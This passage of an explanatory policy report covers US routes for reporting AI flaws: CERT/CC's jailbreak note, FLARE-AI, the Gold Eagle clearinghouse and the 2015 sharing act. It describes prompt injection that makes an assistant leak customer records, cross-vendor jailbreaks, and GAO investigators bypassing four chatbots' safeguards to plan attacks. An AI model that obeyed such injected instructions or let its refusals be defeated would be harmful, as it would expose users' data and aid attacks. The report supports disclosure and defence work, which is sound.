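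CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025. The vendors had very different amounts of warning:

| Vendor | Notified | Days before publication | Reply recorded in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | No statement |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Statement of 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | No statement |
| X | 8 April | 17 | No statement |
| Microsoft | No entry | – | No entry |

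CERT/CC gave no reason for the staggered dates. It may have learned only gradually which chatbots were vulnerable, because each one had to be tested. It published the note five days after the 45-day mark for the vendors it contacted first, but X had little more than two weeks' notice. If CERT/CC had restarted the 45 days for every vendor it added, users of the other vendors' chatbots would have waited another month for the note.

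DeepSeek's reply shows how poorly the usual categories fit a jailbreak. The company said the model had hallucinated, or made up, some of the text in the example, apparently the model's internal parameters and standing instructions, so no real information had leaked. It called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The vendor table accordingly marks DeepSeek "Not Affected" by Kuzsmar's jailbreak, but the main text of the same note lists DeepSeek among the affected services. Both entries are defensible, because DeepSeek admitted that the jailbreak worked but denied that it was a vulnerability.

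The note is weakest on repairs. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the page includes only DeepSeek's statement. Others may have replied privately. Readers cannot tell which companies changed something, what they changed, or whether either method still works. The note names products such as Claude and Gemini without their versions and gives no success rates, so nobody could use it to repeat the test later and compare results.

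The case also did not produce a CVE identifier. In the machine-readable version of CERT/CC's note, the list of identifiers and the severity score fields are empty. Many companies track flaws by CVE number, so this one would not appear in their systems. McIlvenny has said that CERT/CC can issue identifiers for AI flaws, but it did not issue one here, even though it had confirmed the problem across several vendors.

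Still, two finders reported a jailbreak to at least seven competing companies through one coordinator, without having to negotiate with each company's security desk, and a public record followed within two months. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, which is one of its stated grounds for declining a case, but wrote that their systemic nature increased the risk. Anyone reporting flaw C should therefore test the jailbreak on more than one developer's model and put the results at the top of the report.

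### One report for every developer

Coordinating a case like this by hand takes time, and it depends on somebody thinking to contact CERT/CC. A group of researchers has proposed a more systematic arrangement, which grew out of a 2024 workshop where McIlvenny spoke. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) introduces the resulting paper, which has 34 authors from fields including machine learning, security and law.

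Under the proposal, finders would describe flaws in a standard report and follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would open disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A new coordinating center would pass each flaw to all the developers it affects.

Bugcrowd, which runs reporting programmes for AI companies, has similarly argued that email addresses are not enough and that people who find flaws need a secure platform where they can report anonymously and stay in contact. Bugcrowd would gain commercially if developers agreed, but the jailbreak case gives its argument some support.

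FLARE-AI is the group's attempt to build the reporting part. The site first asks the finder whether harm has already happened, whether someone could use the flaw maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site refuses the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the finder fills in a form that changes with their answers. The site then suggests recipients based on the systems named, and the finder chooses which of them should get the report.

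| | VINCE | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it accepts | Vulnerabilities in any company's product | Any AI flaw or incident except child sexual abuse material |
| Required fields | 13 | 6 |
| Who decides which developers hear | CERT/CC's analysts | The finder, from a suggested list |
| After delivery | Analysts, vendors and the finder discuss one case | Each recipient handles its own copy |
| Publication | A public note, normally after 45 days | Left to the finder |

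FLARE-AI has optional fields for several things that CISA's checklist lacks, including the finder's publication plans and statistical evidence that a flaw is repeatable. She can also give a session identifier, which lets a developer find the conversation in its own logs. For flaw C, this information would be a much better starting point than one prompt and one bad answer.

FLARE-AI does not replace a coordinator because it sets no deadline and, by default, keeps no copy of a report on its servers, so nobody there can follow up with a developer that ignores one. Its link to VINCE is meant to fill that gap. According to Carnegie Mellon University, FLARE-AI sends reports to VINCE, where CERT/CC and AISIRT review them and arrange disclosure if they think it is justified. The university also expects CERT/CC to be part of the route to the federal AI clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle.

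In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration and said that it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, the finder could download her report and send it herself. This still saves effort, since they estimate that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. But nobody has yet built the full proposal, in which one center reliably notifies every affected developer.

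Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a system that gathers unpatched flaws would attract attackers, and that large companies can connect to it more easily than small ones. Security researchers they consulted also expected many near-identical reports, because two people may describe the same jailbreak with slightly different prompts. They suggested matching reports by meaning instead of exact wording. CERT/CC's analysts would also have to deal with near-identical reports once they began receiving many from FLARE-AI.

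### Whether developers will take the report

A better system for delivering flaw reports helps only if vendors accept them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that policies rarely accept reports of model-level flaws, with acceptance at 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations. Only 16% of vendors, mostly model developers, stated which AI problems they would consider, while 44% did not mention AI and 39% either rejected AI reports or had no way to receive them. AI companies have since revised some of these policies, so the exact shares may be out of date.

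The large model developers handle jailbreaks unevenly too. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* contrasts two Anthropic programmes. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers is closed. The one for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model is open to anyone, requires no confidentiality agreement, and allows publication once the finder and the company have agreed a date. The article attributes the difference more to outside pressure than to the severity of the danger, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber abilities within days of its launch.

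Confidentiality agreements would also hinder any central scheme. A finder who has signed one with a developer probably cannot report the same jailbreak to CERT/CC, even if it works on five other companies' models. Those companies would then learn of it only if the developer told them, and developers seldom seem to do this. Government AI institutes test models from several developers and might notice a shared weakness, but they work by agreement with each company.

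The guidance on disclosure programmes that CISA and its partners issued in July 2026 would help vendors that have no way to receive reports. It would also help CERT/CC, which needs someone at the company to open a VINCE account and respond. The guidance covers most of what a maintainer has to do for flaw A. However, a chatbot company could set up a programme based on it and still exclude jailbreaks. The finder of flaw C could then go to CERT/CC, which would notify the company anyway.

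## Does the US Gold Eagle clearinghouse cover flaws in AI systems?

Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse for software bugs that AI tools find, covers flaws in AI systems only in part. It suits flaw D (the bug in ordinary software that an AI found) and should also take flaw A (the code-execution bug in software that runs models) if an AI tool found it. However, the executive order behind Gold Eagle does not mention jailbreaks, prompt injection or any other weakness in how a model behaves. Anyone who finds one of these should still report it through VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's platform.

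### What the executive order asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form "an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The Secretary had to consult the national cyber director, CISA and the National Security Agency.

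The order gives the clearinghouse a short list of tasks. Flaw D, a memory error in a widely used file-compression library, shows what each would involve.

- The clearinghouse "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities". Scanning means searching code for flaws. If five companies point their AI models at the same library, they pay for the same search five times while other software goes unexamined. Deconflicting means arranging for some of them to look elsewhere.
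- It "discovers and validates such vulnerabilities". The clearinghouse is supposed to find flaws itself as well as receive reports, and to check that each one is real. To validate flaw D, a tester could feed the library a specially made file and see whether the memory error occurs.
- It "coordinates and prioritizes remediation". Somebody has to decide whether the memory error matters more than the other bugs waiting for the same volunteers, and find people to help with the repair.
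- It also coordinates the "distribution of vulnerability patches". Many products contain a copy of the compression library, and its maintainers don't know who makes them all. A corrected release protects nobody until those vendors and their customers install it.

The order does not require companies to take part. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) described the initiative as mainly a coordination mechanism, which does not direct companies to fix anything.

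Section 3 of the order deals with AI models, but it concerns their ability to attack other systems. The NSA's director uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials might well find flaw C (the jailbreak that works on several developers' models) during that time, but the order contains no procedure for warning the other developers.

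### The launch and the August fact sheet

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline, and said the clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. The White House promised coordination at "a speed and scale never seen before", using the government's existing authorities and resources. It did not name any participating companies or give the number of reports.

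Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury, with support from the Department of War, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CISA's contribution is the easiest to identify, because Gold Eagle depends on the disclosure programme that the agency already ran. The Department of War's is the hardest, because its secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised the clearinghouse in the announcement but listed no work that his department would do for it.

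A CISA fact sheet of 14 August, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), describes Gold Eagle as "a software capability" that takes in "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", checks it and merges reports of the same bug. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure open cases in VINCE.

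If three companies' models find the compression library bug in the same week and all three companies report it to Gold Eagle, the software should confirm the bug, combine the reports and open one VINCE case. As it does for any other flaw, CERT/CC would then contact the maintainers, who would have one report to answer instead of three.

Software that sorts incoming reports covers the middle of the order's task list better than the beginning or end, because it doesn't decide who scans which program or repair anything. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists one further function, getting validated information to vendors, system operators and federal agencies more quickly. As of August, the government had said very little about how any of this would work in practice.

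### Which AI flaws qualify

In the official descriptions of Gold Eagle, "AI" refers to the tool that finds the flaw. The order refers only to software vulnerabilities. At the launch, national cyber director Sean Cairncross called the clearinghouse a means of coordinating "AI discovered vulnerability and patching", and CISA's phrase "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting" also describes how a report is produced. The law firm Paul Hastings described the goal more broadly in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, as closer coordination on "AI-related and AI-assisted cybersecurity issues". Section 2(d) doesn't support this broader reading, but it doesn't expressly exclude flaws in AI products either.

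For everything else, CISA's guidance, as Wiley Rein quotes it, is to "continue to use VINCE". Applying both tests, whether the flaw is in software and whether AI found it, to the four examples gives these routes:

| Flaw | If an AI tool found it | If a person found it without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A: code-execution bug in software that runs models | Gold Eagle, which should open a VINCE case | VINCE |
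| B: prompt injection that makes an assistant leak data | Unclear, so VINCE is the safer choice | VINCE |
| C: jailbreak that works on several developers' models | Probably outside Gold Eagle, so VINCE | VINCE |
| D: bug in ordinary software | Gold Eagle, which should open a VINCE case | Does not arise |

It is unclear whether the clearinghouse covers Flaw B. Companies can use AI to attack their own assistants, trying thousands of hidden instructions until one works, and a report from such a test would be "AI-enabled" in the ordinary sense. It is more debatable whether the report would describe a software vulnerability, since the fix might change the assistant's permissions rather than any code.

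B and C have a stronger case for coverage under CISA's ordinary disclosure programme. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* covers new vulnerabilities in "products and services", and a chatbot is a service. CISA's examples include industrial control systems and medical devices but not AI models. A finder could also argue that a chatbot's refusals are a security control, which would bring a jailbreak within the broad legal definition of a vulnerability. CERT/CC's April 2025 note on two jailbreaks is a useful precedent.

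The choice between the two routes matters mainly because a report sent to Gold Eagle goes through automated checks before it becomes a VINCE case. A memory error either occurs or doesn't when a tester runs the right file, so software can confirm it and match it with other reports of the same fault. A jailbreak works only some of the time and its wording varies, so the same checks could reject flaw C as unproven or treat every variation as a new case.

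For some weeks it was unclear who could submit a report. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that VINCE would let anyone send vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle. In early August the law firm McDonald Hopkins wrote in *Gold Eagle Initiative* that the system was "not currently available for public use" and might be open only to government and critical infrastructure. CISA's August description of an additional reporting channel "at scale" suggests that CISA mainly intends it for organisations with many findings. An individual with one bug to report loses little by using VINCE's ordinary form.

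Gold Eagle is also the wrong place to report an incident, such as the theft of customer records through flaw B. Wiley Rein advises companies to keep reporting incidents through existing channels.

### The surge in AI-found bugs

The administration created Gold Eagle because AI models were finding bugs faster than people could deal with them. This strongly affected open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, who described a flood of AI-generated reports, some of them startlingly accurate. Accurate reports can create more work for volunteers than inaccurate ones, because each requires them to write, test and release a fix.

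The volume of vulnerability fixes has grown since the order. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October batch, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The previous record, nearly 1,000 in September, was about ten times the usual monthly number. Microsoft has fixed more than 4,000 this year, and it credits bug hunting with language models for the increase. Its customers have to test and install all of these fixes.

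In mid-October OpenAI ran an automated search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, with an unreleased model. Hackaday reports the results:

| Stage of OpenAI's search | Result |
|---|---|
| Candidate bugs | 2,300 |
| Bugs that the system reproduced | 1,700 |
| Working exploits that give an ordinary user full control | 948 |
| Cost in API credits | About $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploit |

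The system could not reproduce about a quarter of its candidate bugs, and a maintainer who received the unfiltered list would have to work out which ones to discard. During the search, other contributors patched more than 100 similar kernel bugs, and people were publicly discussing about 300 more. Duplicate work is likely when so many groups examine the same code, which is the reason for deconflicting scans. OpenAI said it would start with the most serious bugs, reporting them to the kernel's developers and submitting patches.

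Broader counts show a smaller rise. In the middle of the year, FIRST, the association of incident response teams, raised its forecast for CVE records in 2026 from 59,000, its February figure, to about 66,000. GitLab's *What CISA's new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026) cites this forecast, along with a Verizon finding that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 days. GitLab sells security tools and has a reason to stress such numbers, but they come from other organisations. In March the security firm Mandiant said that exploits appeared on average seven days before patches.

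But few of the new bugs are urgent. Attackers were already using only one of the flaws Microsoft fixed in October. By then, CISA's catalogue of flaws known to be under attack had gained 26 Microsoft entries, in a year when the company fixed more than 4,000 flaws. A clearinghouse that could identify the dangerous flaws early would save defenders a great deal of work, even if it didn't handle the others.

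### Objections and the government's replies

Critics questioned the Treasury's leadership of Gold Eagle from the start. SC Media noted in July that the administration had not specified which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would fit with CISA's programmes. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and vendors had decades of trust in CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury had "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, argued that Congress had given the job to CISA and that the government should restaff the agency.

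CISA's fact sheet partly answered the question by explaining the link with VINCE and saying that the agency was helping to run the clearinghouse. The Treasury's role also makes some sense, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, Anthropic's powerful bug-finding model. But officials would have to earn the trust that Moussouris described by how they handle real cases.

Access to the data is a harder problem. Moussouris called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries", because one break-in could yield what would otherwise require attacks on many companies. VINCE already held unpatched flaws before Gold Eagle, but hundreds of thousands of reports would make a much more valuable target. At launch, SC Media found no explanation of how the government would protect the information.

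Finders may also want to know whether the NSA, which hacks as well as defends, can read their reports. CISA keeps coordinated-disclosure reports out of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the same should hold for a Gold Eagle report once it becomes a VINCE case. It is less clear what happens to a valid report that the software sets aside.

Several specialists thought the White House had promised too much. Moussouris said that deconflicting scans "only works on the people inside the tent", and that researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought stopping government agencies from duplicating each other's scans was a more realistic goal. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, doubted that validation was still the main difficulty, because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He also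 expected most people to keep reporting to the maintainers first, as OpenAI did with its Linux bugs.

CISA now describes Gold Eagle more modestly than the White House did, as a supplement to private and community efforts rather than a replacement. Industry had already started several similar projects: the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, and Chainguard's Athena. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, said it was unclear why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could put more resources into existing ones. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hoped they could all work together and thought the government could usefully tell people about a vulnerability and what to do about it.

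The most serious objection is about capacity, and the government has only partly answered it. Moussouris said that CERT/CC did not have enough funded analysts for a programme of this size. On Luta Security's website, she compared a disclosure programme that cannot process reports internally to "an organism without a digestive system". Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait weeks or months for review.

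The response has been automation and some hiring. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use AI to analyse and rank reports before they reached CERT/CC. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in the first year of Trump's second term. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said on 9 September that at least 250 prospective employees had tentative offers. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans' Way of Life at Risk*, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June that the agency planned to recruit about 600 people over the next year. These measures may help with sorting reports, but the maintainers of the compression library would still have to repair flaw D in their spare time.

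Companies may also hold back if they think reporting a flaw exposes them to lawsuits or regulators. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, raised this concern in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* and called for clearer protection for those who report. Gold Eagle currently relies on the 2015 sharing act.

### What has happened since September

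Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting associate director for vulnerability management, said on 28 October that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI-powered front end to sort them. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* also reports that he thinks "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored" and needs proof of a flaw's impact before he tells anyone to act. He gave the example of CISA staff using a frontier model to turn a relatively minor denial-of-service weakness, which can only crash or stall a program, into one that lets an attacker run code. A sorting system that judges a bug by its first description could therefore rank it too low.

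Gazlay was describing preparations more than three months after the White House said work was under way. By early November 2026, the agencies did not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle had received, how many became VINCE cases or how many led to a patch. They had not published a list of participants either. Anthropic had said it would take part, but officials had not named the other AI developers involved.

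Moussouris had urged the Treasury in August to record a baseline "or nobody will ever know if this helped". CISA has faced similar criticism over its plans for the CVE programme, which AI-found bugs are also straining. In a September white paper, the agency set out four areas for improving the quality of CVE records. In ITPro's *How CISA plans to shake up the CVE program*, Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck said the plan lacked measurable targets, such as an acceptable error rate or a deadline for completing a record. Gold Eagle could use both measures and also track how long a report waits before maintainers first see it.

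Other government programmes may affect Gold Eagle's workload. California's AI Cyber Defense Program, which Governor Gavin Newsom announced on 10 August, aims to support vulnerability detection across state systems and critical infrastructure, so it could supply reports. Federal civilian agencies are more likely to use the results. After the June order, CISA issued a binding directive that encourages them to choose which flaws to patch first by demonstrated risk and exploitability, and Gold Eagle's validated reports could provide some of the evidence for those decisions.

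## What legal protection covers sharing in the United States?

US companies that share information about cyber threats rely mainly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from several legal risks if they meet its conditions. The act clearly covers flaw A (the code-execution bug in software that runs models) and flaw D (the bug an AI found in ordinary software). It probably covers flaw B (the prompt injection that makes a company's assistant leak data). Whether it covers flaw C (the jailbreak that works on several developers' models) depends on what the jailbreak gets the models to do. The act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

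Lawyers often call the act "CISA 2015", which is easy to confuse with CISA, the agency. Congress created the agency three years later, and it would continue to exist if the act expired.

### What a company gains

The company in flaw B might want to warn other users of the same assistant but worry about the consequences. The act deals with five of its likely concerns:

- Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing itself if the company met the act's conditions. Customers could still sue over the original leak.
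- Competitors may exchange threat information without breaching antitrust law. This matters to AI developers, who sell to the same customers and would otherwise need legal advice before discussing a shared weakness.
- The company keeps any legal privilege. If its lawyers analysed the attack, sharing part of that analysis doesn't give an opponent in court a right to see the rest.
- Government agencies can't release the information in response to a public-records request.
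- Regulators can't use the shared information in enforcement against the company, although they could still act on facts they learned elsewhere.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the act does not require anyone to share information or act on what they receive. A developer could therefore ignore a warning about flaw C without breaching the act.

The act also lets companies monitor their own networks for attacks and take defensive measures on them. However, WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) points out that the liability protection covers monitoring but not operating defensive measures. If the company in flaw B installs a filter that mistakenly deletes a customer's genuine emails, the act won't stop that customer from suing.

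### The conditions

The company must share for a "cybersecurity purpose", meaning to protect an information system or its contents from a threat or vulnerability. Before sharing, it must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The hidden instructions in flaw B would stay in the report, but the company would have to remove the names of the customers whose records leaked.

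Protection also depends on where a company sends the information. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that protection is strongest when a company shares through designated Department of Homeland Security channels, because these bring immunity from lawsuits over the sharing. The act, as codified in the U.S. Code, lists seven "appropriate Federal entities", including the Treasury and the Department of Justice, but emailing one of them doesn't necessarily bring the same immunity. Before using Gold Eagle, which the Treasury leads, a company would do well to check whether its report will go through a designated channel.

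Finally, the information has to be a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure". Both terms depend on other definitions, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) sets out:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cyber threat indicator | Information "necessary to describe or identify" any of a list of things, including a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, a method of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident caused |
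| Defensive measure | Something applied to an information system that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability; it may not destroy or substantially harm someone else's system without consent |
| Security vulnerability | Any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help defeat a security control |
| Security control | A management, operational or technical control that protects an information system or its information against unauthorised efforts to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability |
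| Cybersecurity threat | An action through an information system that may lead to such an unauthorised effort, except speech that the First Amendment protects and actions that only break a consumer's terms of service |

### Testing the four flaws

Whether a flaw qualifies depends mostly on which control it defeats and whether that control protects an information system. No court or agency appears to have published a view on how the definitions apply to prompt injection or jailbreaks, so the answers for flaws B and C are only an interpretation of the wording.

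| Flaw | Control it defeats | What the finder could share | Does the act cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The barrier that stops outsiders running commands on the server | The malformed request; a rule that detects it | Yes, on the plain wording |
| B | The limits on who may see customer records | The hidden instructions; the address that received the records; a block on outside messages | Probably |
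| C | The model's refusal policy | The wording of the jailbreak | Only if the refusal policy is a security control |
| D | The limits on what a compressed file can make a program do | A file that triggers the error; a patch | Yes, on the plain wording |

Flaw D qualifies because the definitions don't mention who or what finds a vulnerability. A company that forwards an AI's unchecked list of suspected bugs has a weaker claim to protection, since some of the bugs won't exist and so aren't vulnerabilities. Checking the list first would avoid that problem.

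The main doubt about flaw B is whether it defeats anything that counts as a control. Any limits the company sets on which records the assistant may open or where it may send them are technical controls. If the only protection was a sentence in the assistant's instructions telling it not to disclose records, that may also be enough, because the definition includes management and operational controls as well as technical ones.

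The indicator definition also covers methods of tricking a legitimate user into enabling the defeat of a control. This describes phishing well, and the assistant in flaw B makes much the same mistake as an employee who falls for a phishing email. It is unclear whether a program can be a "user", but the company doesn't need to rely on this part of the definition if the hidden instructions are a method of exploiting a vulnerability.

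### Is a refusal policy a security control?

A refusal policy easily qualifies as a technical control because developers enforce refusals through training and filters. It is harder to say what the policy protects, which depends on the request.

- A model that refuses to reveal another user's data protects information held in its own system. This refusal very likely qualifies.
- A model that refuses to write malware protects other people's systems. The definition refers to "an information system", without requiring it to be the one on which the control runs, so this refusal could qualify. A court might object that the user would still have to launch the malware, which makes the refusal too remote from any attack.
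- A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison protects people. No information system is at risk, so this refusal probably doesn't qualify.

The same jailbreak may defeat all three refusals, so legal protection can depend on which examples the finder includes in her report. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes recent tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Investigators bypassed the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, each in less than 12 hours. They used two of the platforms to plan a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. A method that produced only the explosives plan would probably fall outside the act. One that produced the grid plan would be more likely to qualify if the plan targeted industrial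 control systems, which count as information systems under the act.

The broader argument that any jailbreak harms a system's integrity is weaker, because in security, integrity normally means that nobody has improperly altered a system or its data. A jailbreak usually affects one conversation and leaves the model unchanged. The same argument arises under the playbook's definition of an incident. CERT/CC's 2025 note on two jailbreaks doesn't settle what the statute means.

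The act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, and someone who gets prohibited instructions out of a consumer chatbot may have done nothing more than that. Some reports about jailbreaks could still be covered, because a method of defeating a security control is an indicator in its own right, and that part of the definition doesn't use the word "threat". But a security control must guard against "unauthorized" efforts, and a developer's opponent in court could argue that Congress didn't mean that word to include mere breaches of consumer terms.

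If the refusal policy counts as a control, the jailbreak prompt is an indicator because it describes how to defeat that control. The act would cover the model's answer only as far as defenders need it to understand the method, so a finder should include only enough of the answer to show that the prompt worked. A complaint that a chatbot gives offensive or false answers, with no control defeated, would not be an indicator.

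Information that falls outside the act can still be lawful to share. A developer could warn its competitors about flaw C without the act's protection, but its lawyers would first have to check antitrust law, privacy law and its contracts with users.

### What specialists think of the definitions

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that the law's current definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". He would still like Congress to update them, for example to cover distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. Such an attack could consist entirely of ordinary questions sent through paid accounts, which may be hard to describe as defeating a security control.

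The Congressional Research Service has also noted that the act doesn't specifically address AI, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 20 November, reports that several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and it includes improving threat information sharing among its 16 policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told GAO that uncertainty over liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools voluntarily, and that the act's age makes AI-specific threats difficult to report.

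### What the act does for an independent researcher

The act's definition of a private entity includes individuals, so a researcher working alone can share an indicator on the same terms as a company. If she reports flaw A to CISA through a designated channel, the server's maintainers can't successfully sue her for making the report.

The act doesn't protect the testing that precedes sharing. It authorises people to monitor their own systems, or other systems with the owner's consent, so it doesn't cover a researcher who breaks into a stranger's server to confirm flaw A. It also doesn't override contracts or terms of service. A developer could still close the researcher's account for attempting a jailbreak, or enforce a confidentiality agreement she had signed.

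The safe harbor that Longpre and Appel describe would help most AI researchers more than the act would, because it covers testing, where they take most of their legal risk.

### Expiry and renewal

Congress limited the act to ten years because of concerns about the powers it granted, according to Lawfare (2025). Since the limit ran out, Congress has extended the act three times, each time in a spending bill.

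| Period | Status of the act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force under the original ten-year limit |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force after a first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force after a second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force after a third extension, signed on 2 September |

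During a lapse, companies may still share information, but the act doesn't protect what they share then. Information they shared while the act was in force keeps its protection. After the February renewal, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that the lapses and short renewals made it difficult for companies to know whether they could rely on the act.

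It is hard to tell how much sharing the lapses prevented. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. His members already share regularly, so he can judge their behaviour better than that of companies that never began. Many companies with AI flaws to report are probably new to sharing, and the uncertainty may matter more to them.

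### The Senate dispute and section 1706

Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have pushed for a ten-year extension with no other changes. A second bill from Peters would also have applied the liability protection retroactively to the lapse in autumn 2025.

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked these efforts. He wants any long-term renewal to bar federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Paul objects to CISA's attempts under the Biden administration to influence how platforms moderated posts. Peters has accused him of confusing the agency with the act.

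The House has tried to bypass the dispute through the annual defence bill, which it passed on 22 July 2026. Section 1706 would extend the act through 2035 and add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk (2026). It would also update the government's sharing procedures, address the use of AI for cybersecurity, and require the government to remain able to share indicators in real time. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked the bill's negotiators to keep the section.

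These changes would give companies that report flaws A and D nine more years of certainty. A definition of AI would not by itself make a refusal policy a security control, so coverage of flaw C would probably remain in doubt. Lawfare argued in 2025 that a simple renewal was the best course, even though some proponents wanted to broaden the information the act covers. As a compromise, Daniel proposed a medium-term renewal of the current text to give Congress time to write better definitions.

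On 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on its version of the defence bill, by 50 votes to 46, when Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the bill's cost. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that by early December some lawmakers feared the bill would fail for the first time in decades.

On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the process for a Senate vote on a package that would fund the government past 11 December and might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) quotes him saying that negotiations were continuing and that the text would have to come out that weekend. It was still unclear whether the package would include section 1706, another short extension of the act, or neither. Without an extension, a third lapse would begin on 12 December.

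If Congress chooses another short extension, the politics will change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of Paul's committee, co-sponsored Peters's original ten-year bill. She has also said one of the committee's first hearings will examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, which could be a chance to revisit the definitions.

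### ANCHOR-CI and the older council's protection

The 2015 sharing act protects specific pieces of information, but companies also want open-ended discussions with each other and the government. Until 2025 they held these through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), whose liability protection let executives discuss incidents as a group with less fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble.

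The Department of Homeland Security dismantled CIPAC and replaced it about 15 months later with ANCHOR-CI, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure. ANCHOR-CI's charter restores a formal place for these discussions but omits the liability protection. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's sharing center, said in Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* that the government must address the legal exposure that keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

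For example, several hospitals might find that they all use the assistant in flaw B. At an ANCHOR-CI meeting, a hospital could describe the hidden instructions and probably rely on the 2015 sharing act for protection, since the instructions are an indicator. If the hospitals then discussed whether to stop buying from the vendor, they would no longer be sharing an indicator, and the vendor might accuse them of an illegal boycott. CIPAC's protection gave executives more confidence to have that kind of discussion.

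### The pending incident-reporting rule

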